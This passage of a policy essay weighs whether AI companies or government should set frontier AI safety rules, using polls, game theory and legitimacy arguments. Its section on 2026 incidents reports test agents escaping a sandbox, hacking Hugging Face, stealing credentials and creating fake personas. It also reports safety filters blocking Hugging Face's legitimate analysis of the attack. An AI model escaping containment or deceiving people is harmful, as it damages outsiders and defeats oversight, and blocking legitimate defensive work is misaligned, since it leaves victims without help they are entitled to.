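| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too lax than too strict | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
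| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

AI experts and the American public differ widely on benefits and jobs, which supports premise 2, but they hardly differ on regulation. The average expert is much more hopeful about AI than the average American but still worries that the rules will be too weak.

The answers about truck drivers suggest that not every difference between experts and the public is a sign of the experts' ignorance. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer driving jobs, perhaps because they thought more highly of the technology. McClain and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 51% of experts thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, against 19% of the public. An expert may well be right about when driverless trucks will arrive. But nobody can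 work out from knowledge of neural networks what a driver who loses his job is owed, or how large a risk of disaster is worth taking for a cure for cancer. Premise 2 is much more damaging when the disagreement is about questions like these.

Pew's experts also poorly represent the people who run frontier companies. Many work at universities, and Pew could not weight the answers to match the field because nobody knows its true make-up. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business, so a survey of executives alone would probably find them further from the public.

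An earlier survey, reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019), came closer to the people in charge by studying the politics of more than 600 technology entrepreneurs. According to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, the researchers carried it out in February 2017, using a list they built from the business database Crunchbase. Two of them said in an interview with Stanford's business school that wealthy founders were more liberal than all but the most ardent progressives on taxes, trade and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation.

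Many of the founders would accept higher taxes, which counts against the crudest form of premise 2, in which rich technologists simply want to keep their money. But they differed most from their usual political allies on whether government should tell companies what to do, as a safety rule does. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than five years and covers technology founders in general, so it can't show what the heads of AI companies think about safety rules now, though it does suggest a habit of mind in the business culture they came from. The technology policy commentator Charles Mok had a similar impression at a Politico summit in San Francisco on 1 December 2026. His *The Tech Bros and the Pols* (2026) describes an industry and a political class whose views on AI show no sign of converging.

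*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a different poll that month, in which half of voters said AI was developing too fast.

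*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. An executive who says competition with China means the country can't slow down is appealing to a goal that far fewer adults prioritize than human control.

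Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The comparison left out polls whose respondents had signed themselves up. Any one poll could mislead because wording affects the results. For example, offering a middle answer changes how many people sound negative. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults a question without this emotional language, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

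In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This finding sounds the most dramatic but may be the least useful for premise 2, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would presumably give the same answer. Many insiders sound much like the public on catastrophic risk, and nearly 1,400 of them signed the July letter asking for work on ways to slow down.

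Premise 2 is therefore well supported on jobs and on who will benefit from AI, and reasonably well supported on founders' views of regulation. The support is weak on how dangerous AI is and whether the field is moving too fast. People in the industry often share the country's fears but build the technology anyway, more because of their interests and competition between companies than out of ignorance.

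### Moving the companies and binding them

Suppose Congress removed only the geographic insulation, by making the frontier companies close their headquarters and spread their staff evenly over the fifty states. The same people would own the companies, and the same executives would approve releases. But an engineer in Nebraska would have neighbours who sell crop insurance and a brother-in-law who drives a truck, and after a few years she would understand their hopes and fears much better.

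So she would be less insulated in what she knows, perhaps much less. Her interests would hardly change, because her shares might still rise on the day the insurance agency replaced its staff with software. Accountability wouldn't change at all. Her neighbours could complain to her, but they couldn't stop the next release, just as a bus driver who lives two streets from OpenAI's offices can't stop one today. Moving might even strengthen the companies politically, since every senator would then have a local employer to protect.

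An AI company could stay where it is but answer to a panel of 200 adults, drawn by lot to match the country in age, region, income and politics. Before each major release, the company would have to explain the risks to the panel, which could veto the release. The engineers would still live in San Francisco, go to the same parties and own the same shares, and they would know no more about the rest of the country than before. But if the panel thought a 1% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was too high, the release wouldn't happen.

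Most of the complaint in premise 3 no longer applies to that company. The panel's members would resemble the country but not be fully accountable to it, since nobody could vote them out, and they would depend on the company for much of their information. People abroad would have no seats, and a rival without a panel could release whatever it liked. Still, the panel would leave a critic with far less to complain about than the fifty offices would.

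The difference in interests needs a separate remedy. Sun's essay describes an April white paper in which OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. If the stake were large enough, the insurance agent would profit when the engineer did, and their views on which risks are worth taking might move closer. But without voting rights, the agent would still have no say in which risks the engineer took.

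The argument is strongest when it is about accountability. Criticism of the Silicon Valley bubble is mostly about what engineers don't know about the rest of the country, but premises 3 and 4 would hold almost as well if they knew more. The accountability version is also easier to prove, because it only requires that the people who bear the results can't overrule the engineers, regardless of what the engineers believe or where they live.

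### Warnings from inside

One objection is that many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people in the industry, who are hard to call ignorant of the public's fears. Company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders note, while President Trump has resisted one because of China. *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in July that executives had joined economists in asking for different rules. KQED's *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI* (2026) reports that Larsen, who once favoured a "middle path", now wants to shut down all the data centers.

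That is a good objection to the claim about knowledge, but not to the claim about accountability, because a chief executive who publishes a frank warning still decides alone how much to heed it. Insiders also disagree with each other, and the public has no way to choose which of them wins. Sun found that "doomer" has become an insult in venture capital for anyone who wants to slow down.

Sun adds that the companies spent their early years talking mainly to investors and recruits. An executive who didn't care much about safety had reason to sound as if he did, because the best researchers wanted to hear it. That makes the warnings poor evidence of how a company will act, even if they are sincere. They may even help the insulation argument, since anyone who says that his product might kill everyone has more or less conceded that the decision to build it isn't a private one.

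### Whether the public is just unfamiliar with AI

People often fear a new technology and then get used to it. If that explains the polls, the public's judgement might deserve less weight than the engineers', and companies could reasonably wait for the fear to pass.

The evidence mostly points the other way. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans' views in a Pew poll were overwhelmingly negative even though they were using AI more than ever. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that hostility has risen with familiarity. Across countries, people in wealthy nations with many daily users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

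None of this proves that using AI makes people dislike it. Wealthy countries have more office jobs to lose, for example, and Americans have heard years of alarming statements from AI executives. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause of people's fear, that fear should have fallen as use rose, and it hasn't.

A narrower objection, that the public can be wrong about particular dangers, is harder to answer. Sun, for example, thinks legislators would be wrong to spend their time on the widespread worry about how much water data centers use. A rule-maker that only followed the polls would make mistakes of this kind. The reply is that estimating a danger is different from deciding whether to accept it. Hydrologists can measure how much water a data center uses, and toxicologists can estimate how likely a chemical is to cause cancer, but neither group gets to decide by itself what a town must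 put up with.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Americans already live under decisions made by people they can't vote out. Federal judges serve for life. The governors of the Federal Reserve serve terms of up to fourteen years and set interest rates that can put people out of work. Most of them are well off and belong to a small professional circle. If premise 4 counts against AI companies, it might seem to count against the Federal Reserve as well.

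These officials, however, answer indirectly to voters. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and Congress wrote the law that gives the Federal Reserve its powers and can change it. Voters' control over them is slow and loose, and some people think it is too loose. But nobody outside Anthropic appointed Amodei to decide how much biological risk Americans should accept, and under present law nobody outside the company can dismiss him for deciding badly. Premise 4 is more defensible if it only requires decision-makers to answer to the public indirectly. A company that made its own choices within limits set by Congress would meet that requirement.

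Customers can stop paying, but that gives no say to third parties whose computers a model breaks into, or to a clerk replaced by software her employer bought.

### Washington is insulated too

Perhaps the most common reply to the argument is that politicians are no less insulated. The best-known evidence is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

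Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, while the views of the affluent had a large effect. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

Critics have pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a small advantage that falls far short of rule by the wealthy. Gilens and Page had already allowed that ordinary people often get what they want because richer people want it too.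 The two sides differ mainly on whether that should count as representation. Both analyses define the rich as people at the 90th income percentile, who are well-paid professionals rather than billionaires, so they provide little evidence about the influence of people as rich as the founders of AI companies.

Rich and middle-income Americans may well disagree about AI. If founders still dislike regulation as much as they did in 2017, and most voters want more of it, then average citizens can't rely on the wealthy happening to want the same safety rules to get them passed. The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. These are reasons to worry that Congress won't correct the companies.

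Writing from the right, Laffin (2026) goes further in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*. He argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. The AP-NORC poll gives some reason to doubt this. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers and innovation, though they divided more over the environment and foreign competition. That is enough agreement to write some rules, even if it falls well short of a shared morality.

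Even if the government is as insulated from the country as its harshest critics say, that doesn't make the companies any less insulated, so it doesn't justify leaving them in control. Voters can also remove a government, however clumsily. They voted the president's party out of the White House in 2020 and again in 2024, and federal AI policy changed direction after the second election.

### What the argument leaves open

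If the insulation argument succeeds, it rules out letting the companies alone set the safety rules, but it leaves open who should set them instead. A legislature, a court or a citizens' panel with a veto could each satisfy premise 4, provided that it could overrule the companies and was answerable, directly or indirectly, to the people at risk. The four premises also allow the companies to do much of the work, such as writing a first draft or running the tests, as long as somebody else can reject the result.

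Some parts of government would also do badly by this standard. A security agency that sets a secret threshold answers to voters through the president, but voters can hardly punish a decision they never hear about. The agency's staff might also live as close together in the Washington suburbs as the engineers do in San Francisco. The agency is still more accountable than a company, because Congress can question its director and cut its budget, but the difference is smaller than the word "government" suggests.

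The public seems to want a regulator but distrust the people who would run it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. A voter can consistently want someone to be in charge of the companies and think poorly of those who might do it. Supporters of government regulation still have to show that the government can test a model competently and would stop one that failed.

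## The case for government

Supporters of government rules argue that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to strangers, that competition pushes even careful companies to take less care, and that nobody gave companies the right to decide what risks other people run. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Better incentives, for example, would address the first two but not the third.

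### Harm to outsiders

External harm is harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, such as the neighbours of a factory with a smoking chimney. The argument from external harm goes like this:

1. Some of the harm that a frontier model can do falls on people who neither make it nor buy it.
2. A company gives less weight to their losses than to its own.
3. These people can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the model or by paying the company to be careful.
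4. Government can make the company take their losses into account, by requiring precautions or by making it pay for damage.
5. Therefore government should set at least some of the safety rules.

Suppose a company with no rivals is deciding whether to run one more safety test. Skipping the test saves the company $3 million, but creates a 1% chance that the model will do $1 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $10 million. Society as a whole is therefore $7 million worse off in expectation if the company skips the test. A company that considers only its own finances will still skip it, even if nobody there is malicious or in a hurry.

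The outsiders don't know who they are until the harm has happened, so they can't offer the company 4 to run the test, even though the deal would leave both sides better off.

Lawsuits can help, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. In this example, the company will run the test if it expects to bear more than 30% of the outsiders' loss, since 30% of 10 is 3. But the victims have to find out who harmed them and then win in court. If they manage each of these half the time, the company expects to bear only 25% of the loss, and it skips the test. The company may also be too small to pay. If it is worth 200, it can't pay 1,000 in damages, so even if every victim wins, its expected bill is 1% of 200, or 2. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, where a rule that applies beforehand is most needed.

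### The hacking incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models were meant to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident.

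The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cyber test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down |
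| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face caught the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported the break-in to law enforcement. By then the agents had taken credentials and some internal data, and had downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also got into accounts on four other services.

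When Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. One company's safety rules can therefore also hinder outsiders, which is a reason to have someone review those rules with outsiders' interests in mind.

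The decision on 27 June resembles the skipped test, in that stopping would have delayed OpenAI while carrying on put other companies at risk. But OpenAI's report suggests that the decision owed more to ignorance than to calculation, since the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were passing messages to one another, or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Ignorance also depends partly on incentives, because a company that expected to pay for damage to others would have had more reason to find out what its agents were doing.

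OpenAI decided for itself how much to publish and when. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Helen Toner was asking for far more detail so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*). Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI later published a long report and brought in outside reviewers.

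Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's investigation had found further breakouts. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. The UK government's AI Security Institute said that during its tests of the two companies' models, agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. In late September OpenAI confirmed that in the middle of the year its agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, which houses the federal government's own AI testing centre. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) adds that the company did not notice at the time.

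*AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Such episodes can be harmless, so their number is a poor measure of harm, but it makes the Hugging Face incident hard to treat as a freak accident.

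### Whether existing law is enough

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, doesn't think the attack on his company calls for a new regulator. He thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). His view deserves some weight because his company was the victim, although new rules might also burden his AI business.

Delangue said in July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He is probably right, which makes existing law hard to use. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that legislators wrote the hacking laws assuming that a human intended the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Lawyers and lawmakers have considered the Computer Fraud and Abuse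 Act (the main federal hacking law), the Federal Trade Commission's powers and new legislation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear-cut answer.

A victim can still sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* covers an event where one speaker noted that the United States went three decades without a legal framework for social media and relied on liability suits instead. The latest result, a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, came long after the harm. Courts are also part of government, so Delangue and the regulators mostly disagree about whether government should act before or after the damage.

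Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports that scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum met in November to discuss what the Hugging Face attack reveals about how government should respond. Legal writers disagree about the attack's main lesson. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, Klonick (2026) rejects the idea that the lesson is about AI going rogue, and warns that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. A regulator focused on rogue AI might, for example, neglect more mundane requirements for how companies seal off their tests. Her warning matters for what the rules should contain, but it does not refute the argument from external harm, because Hugging Face lost the same data whether a model went rogue or a company failed to seal off its test environment.

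### The race between companies

The company that skipped a test to save 3 had no rivals. With a rival, companies can also end up harming themselves:

1. Frontier companies are so close together that caution costs a company customers and its place in the race.
2. Each company therefore does better by skipping a costly safety test, whatever its rival does.
3. If they all skip it, they all do worse than if they had all tested.
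4. Promises to each other won't hold, because each company gains by breaking its own.
5. Government can punish companies that skip the test, which makes testing the better choice for each of them.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to test. This table shows invented payoffs, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

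If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 8 by skipping, so A should skip. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by skipping, so A should still skip. B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the government charges a penalty of 4 for skipping tests. A company that skips while its rival tests gets 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by testing. If its rival also skips, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, which is less than the 1 it would get by testing alone. Both companies therefore test and get 5, and neither pays the penalty. This helps explain why some executives ask for rules that would bind them, though they may also hope to shape the rules.

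A penalty only works if companies think inspectors are likely enough to catch them. A company whose rival tests gains an extra 3 by skipping its own tests, so with a penalty of 4, inspectors have to catch more than three-quarters of skipped tests. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be above 6. A government with weak inspectors can compensate with heavier fines, but only up to a point, because juries, judges and legislators dislike ruining a company over one missed test.

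The companies might also police each other, since they release new models again and again. Suppose each promises to test for as long as the other does, and to skip for ever once the other has skipped. A company that breaks the promise gets 8 now and 3 in every later round, instead of 5 in every round. If it cares about each round *d* times as much as the one before, keeping the promise pays when

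5/(1 − *d*) > 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*),

which works out as *d* > 0.6. So two companies that give the next round more than 60% of the weight of this one could keep each other honest without any government. This is the best case for industry agreements such as the September accord. But each company would have to see whether the other had really run its tests, which outsiders at present mostly can't. And a company that believes the next model will decide the race has little reason to care about the rounds after it.

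After testifying to the Senate in 2023 beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2023) wrote in *Controlling AI* that he thought Altman at least partly sincere in asking for regulation. He argued that this made no difference, because Satya Nadella of Microsoft would still be free to race ahead if he wanted to. Marcus pointed out that nobody would leave the drug industry entirely to regulate itself. He wanted an approval process for AI systems before large-scale release, audits by independent outsiders afterwards, and strong liability laws.

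This argument depends on caution putting a company at a commercial disadvantage. If hospitals and banks paid enough extra for a well-tested model, skipping tests against a careful rival might bring in 4 rather than 8, and a company facing a careful rival would have no reason to skip them. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because its competitors were racing ahead, which is some evidence that caution makes a company fall behind, although any company that wanted to drop an awkward promise would have said the same. The employees who signed the July letter had less to gain by describing the pressure, so their account is better evidence.

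### The right to decide

Imagine that the companies paid for all the harm they did and had stopped racing. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher David Estlund gives a reason why it shouldn't simply be whoever knows the most. Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes:

1. A safety rule for frontier AI settles which risks other people must live with.
2. To settle that for people who disagree, a rule-maker needs legitimacy, meaning the right to make rules for others, as well as skill.
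3. Expertise doesn't by itself confer legitimacy.
4. Elections and courts confer at least some.
5. Therefore government should have the final say.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some answers to political questions are better than others and that some people know the answers better, though many defenders of democracy would rather deny both claims. He argues that it doesn't follow that those people should be in charge, and he calls the mistake of thinking so the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should have an operation, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to have it. Likewise, Anthropic's staff may be right that a particular biological risk is worth taking, but that alone doesn't entitle them to take it on behalf of everyone else.

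Estlund thinks authority over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can doubt any list of experts, even a good one, because whatever makes people knowledgeable may also give them shared biases that nobody has spotted. In AI, the bias is easy to spot, since many of the people who know the most own shares in AI companies.

Estlund argues that a decision procedure has to do better than chance at finding good answers, which rules out tossing a coin even though a coin is perfectly impartial. He compares democracy with a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and partly because nobody needs to accept that one citizen is wiser than another.

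Elections give each adult an equal vote on who makes the rules. Courts let a single person or company challenge a rule, and they require officials to show that the law allows what they did. A developer barred from releasing a model could demand the regulator's reasons before a judge. Someone whose computer the model might break into could also go to court if she thought the regulator had ignored its duty. Neither has such a right against a decision made inside a company.

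Where the buyer bears the risk, a libertarian could fairly reply that companies don't need legitimacy, because they sell a product and don't rule anybody. That reply is weaker for Hugging Face, which had bought nothing that exposed it to OpenAI's test. People do impose small risks on strangers without asking permission, for instance by driving. But they have to keep to speed limits set by a legislature, and even unusually good drivers can't choose their own.

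If Estlund is right that elections and courts have authority partly because they do better than chance, then a government that set AI safety rules by guesswork would have a weak claim to have them obeyed.

### A government without the skills

The main objection to government setting the rules is that it isn't competent to do so. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 3,000 times as much private funding as CAISI, the federal testing centre, gets in a year.

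Government teams have nonetheless found gaps in the companies' safeguards. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November that its investigators had posed as would-be attackers and got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They obtained a usable plan for a bombing and another for attacking the power grid, each in under 12 hours.

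Britain's AI Security Institute offers a more mixed example. It noticed a problem in one of its own tests and contained it within about an hour, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Summer of Rogue AI*. OpenAI took about a week to notice its own activity after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the incidents differed in size and complexity. The AI Security Institute had also lost control of an agent, so having governments run the tests doesn't remove the danger to outsiders. Still, its quick response is strong evidence that governments can employ people who understand these systems.

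The most developed reply is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on the ability to regulate well later. The paper assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that government will have to oversee a technology with such military importance. Hiring scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late or rush into harsh and clumsy rules. On this view, the government's present incompetence is a reason to start building its regulatory capacity now, since it will probably end up regulating whether it is competent or not.

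Winter and Bullock write that even if the money has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of making the transition go better would justify the cost many times over. A measure with a 5% chance of working is worth funding if the benefits of success are more than 20 times its cost. A testing centre with $1 billion a year, a hundred times today's budget, would therefore have to bring benefits of more than $20 billion a year if it worked. Preventing one cyberattack on a national power grid might be enough.

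This reasoning is persuasive about how much to spend in total but less helpful in choosing what to fund, because almost any programme can be justified when the stakes are this high. Even with more money, government can't quickly hire people whom the companies pay in shares that might make them rich. Winter and Bullock wrote in April, before the attack on Hugging Face. They would have government act once it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but people can disagree for years about whether that moment has come.

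A rule-maker can also hire or consult experts without handing them the decision. Judges, for example, regularly rule on medical negligence without having been to medical school. A rule-maker needs enough skill to tell a good expert from a bad one, which is a lower standard than being able to build a frontier model.

### Slowness

Legislatures act much more slowly than AI develops. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to get ahead of home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A law written today about a particular kind of chatbot could become obsolete just as quickly.

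Some rules, however, would stay useful as models change. For example, a law could require any company whose AI agents break out of a test to tell a regulator within 72 hours. This requirement would apply equally well to the models of 2030 because it doesn't depend on how the agents got out or which model was involved. Such a law might also have made a difference in July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Broadband Breakfast reports that consensus is most likely to form soon on transparency and incident reporting.

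Congress can draft legislation quickly, but passing it is harder. Within two days of OpenAI's admission, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that if Congress does not act, states have an opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

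The race argument is also a reason to worry less about how slowly governments make rules. A company can change its own policy in a day but can't change its rivals' policies, so a slow rule that covers every company may do more than a quick change at one of them.

### Borders

AI can do harm in places American law does not reach. In September the California security startup Calif revealed that it had used AI to find a serious flaw in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The search took two days, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026), and within another week the researchers had built a program that could have spread from one user's account to the next. Calif had warned WeChat's Chinese owner, Tencent, in July, which let Tencent fix the flaw and protect hundreds of millions of users, most of them Chinese.

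*Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), an opinion piece for Semafor, quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in the United States and China, as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". The WeChat case supports her, but it also depended on Calif's good intentions. A less scrupulous firm could have sold what it found, and users would then have wanted somebody with the power to punish it.

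American courts can easily reach most of the leading American developers, so Congress can regulate how OpenAI tests its models even if the harm occurs abroad. Congress has far less control over a Chinese developer, or over a model whose weights anyone can download. A speaker quoted by Broadband Breakfast said, "No one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models." Self-regulation has the same limit, since Anthropic's safety policy doesn't bind a Chinese company either.

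Countries can be caught in the same race as companies, and theirs is harder to stop. If the United States and China take the places of A and B, each does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, but no world government can impose the penalty of 4. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) warns both governments that winning the race will matter little if it creates "hazards that no country can contain". Two governments that can inspect each other's tests might keep a bargain, as two companies might and as governments have sometimes done with nuclear weapons. Until they do, national rules can remove the pressure to skip tests that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other, but not the pressure from abroad.

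A government's right to decide also ends at its border. A WeChat user in Shanghai cannot vote in American elections, although an American model might harm her.

### Lost innovation

Rules can also do harm by preventing good things. Winter and Bullock, who share much of this worry, think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels. They also think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks good in hindsight.

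Regulation can also delay benefits to the public, which is a more serious objection than companies' complaints about paperwork. A company doesn't collect all the benefits of its model, just as it doesn't bear all the harm. Suppose a safety test would avert an expected loss of 10 but delay a model by a month, and in that month the model would have given outsiders benefits worth 12 through better medicines and cheaper services. The public would be better off if the company skipped the test, but a regulator who counted only the harm would wrongly require it.

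So the argument from external harm justifies only those precautions that benefit outsiders more than they burden everyone. Winter and Bullock try to avoid this trade-off by focusing on measures that cost taxpayers money but barely slow the companies, such as hiring experts and collecting information. These measures are sensible, and even a committed opponent of regulation could accept much of what they propose. But they don't cover cases where a test shows that a model is dangerous and somebody has to hold it back, which always involves some sacrifice.

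Supporters of government regulation tell people who want none that hardly anyone defends a free market in nuclear weapons, whatever they think about nuclear power. The case for stopping an AI model is likewise strongest where a single failure could kill many people or disable a power grid, because the possible loss outweighs months of delayed benefits. These are also the dangers that security agencies know best.

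## Giving the job to security agencies

A tester can't tell whether a model could help somebody design a nuclear weapon without knowing which of its answers are right, and the facts needed to judge them are largely classified. An agency with its own weapons scientists could run the test properly, but a civilian regulator whose staff had no security clearances could not. Intelligence agencies also know about attackers' abilities. If the NSA has seen a foreign group fail to break into a power company because it lacked a particular skill, it has good reason to test models for that skill. A regulator that relied on public reports might spend its time testing for skills attackers already have.

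Security agencies can help guard a model as well as test it. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without the company's safeguards, and the most capable thieves work for foreign governments. A company's security team sees only what happens on its own network. The NSA spies on foreign governments, so it may learn of a theft before it starts.

Governments can also move faster with national security powers than through a civilian regulator's rule-making, which can take years. On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and late that night the company switched both off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. But Commerce is a civilian department, not a security agency. It could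 act within a day because it used export controls.

### The June order

The arrangement that President Trump built in 2026 gives security agencies a large role but few formal powers. It begins with his executive order of 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the procedure has four steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
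2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The partners are meant to give defenders a head start. In the order, Trump also tells agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a hospital can find and fix the flaws in its systems before the public gets a model, a criminal who later uses that model will find less to exploit.

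An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, but Trump abandoned it in May. Ninety days is about as long as one top American company's lead over another, so developers had a strong reason to prefer 30 days.

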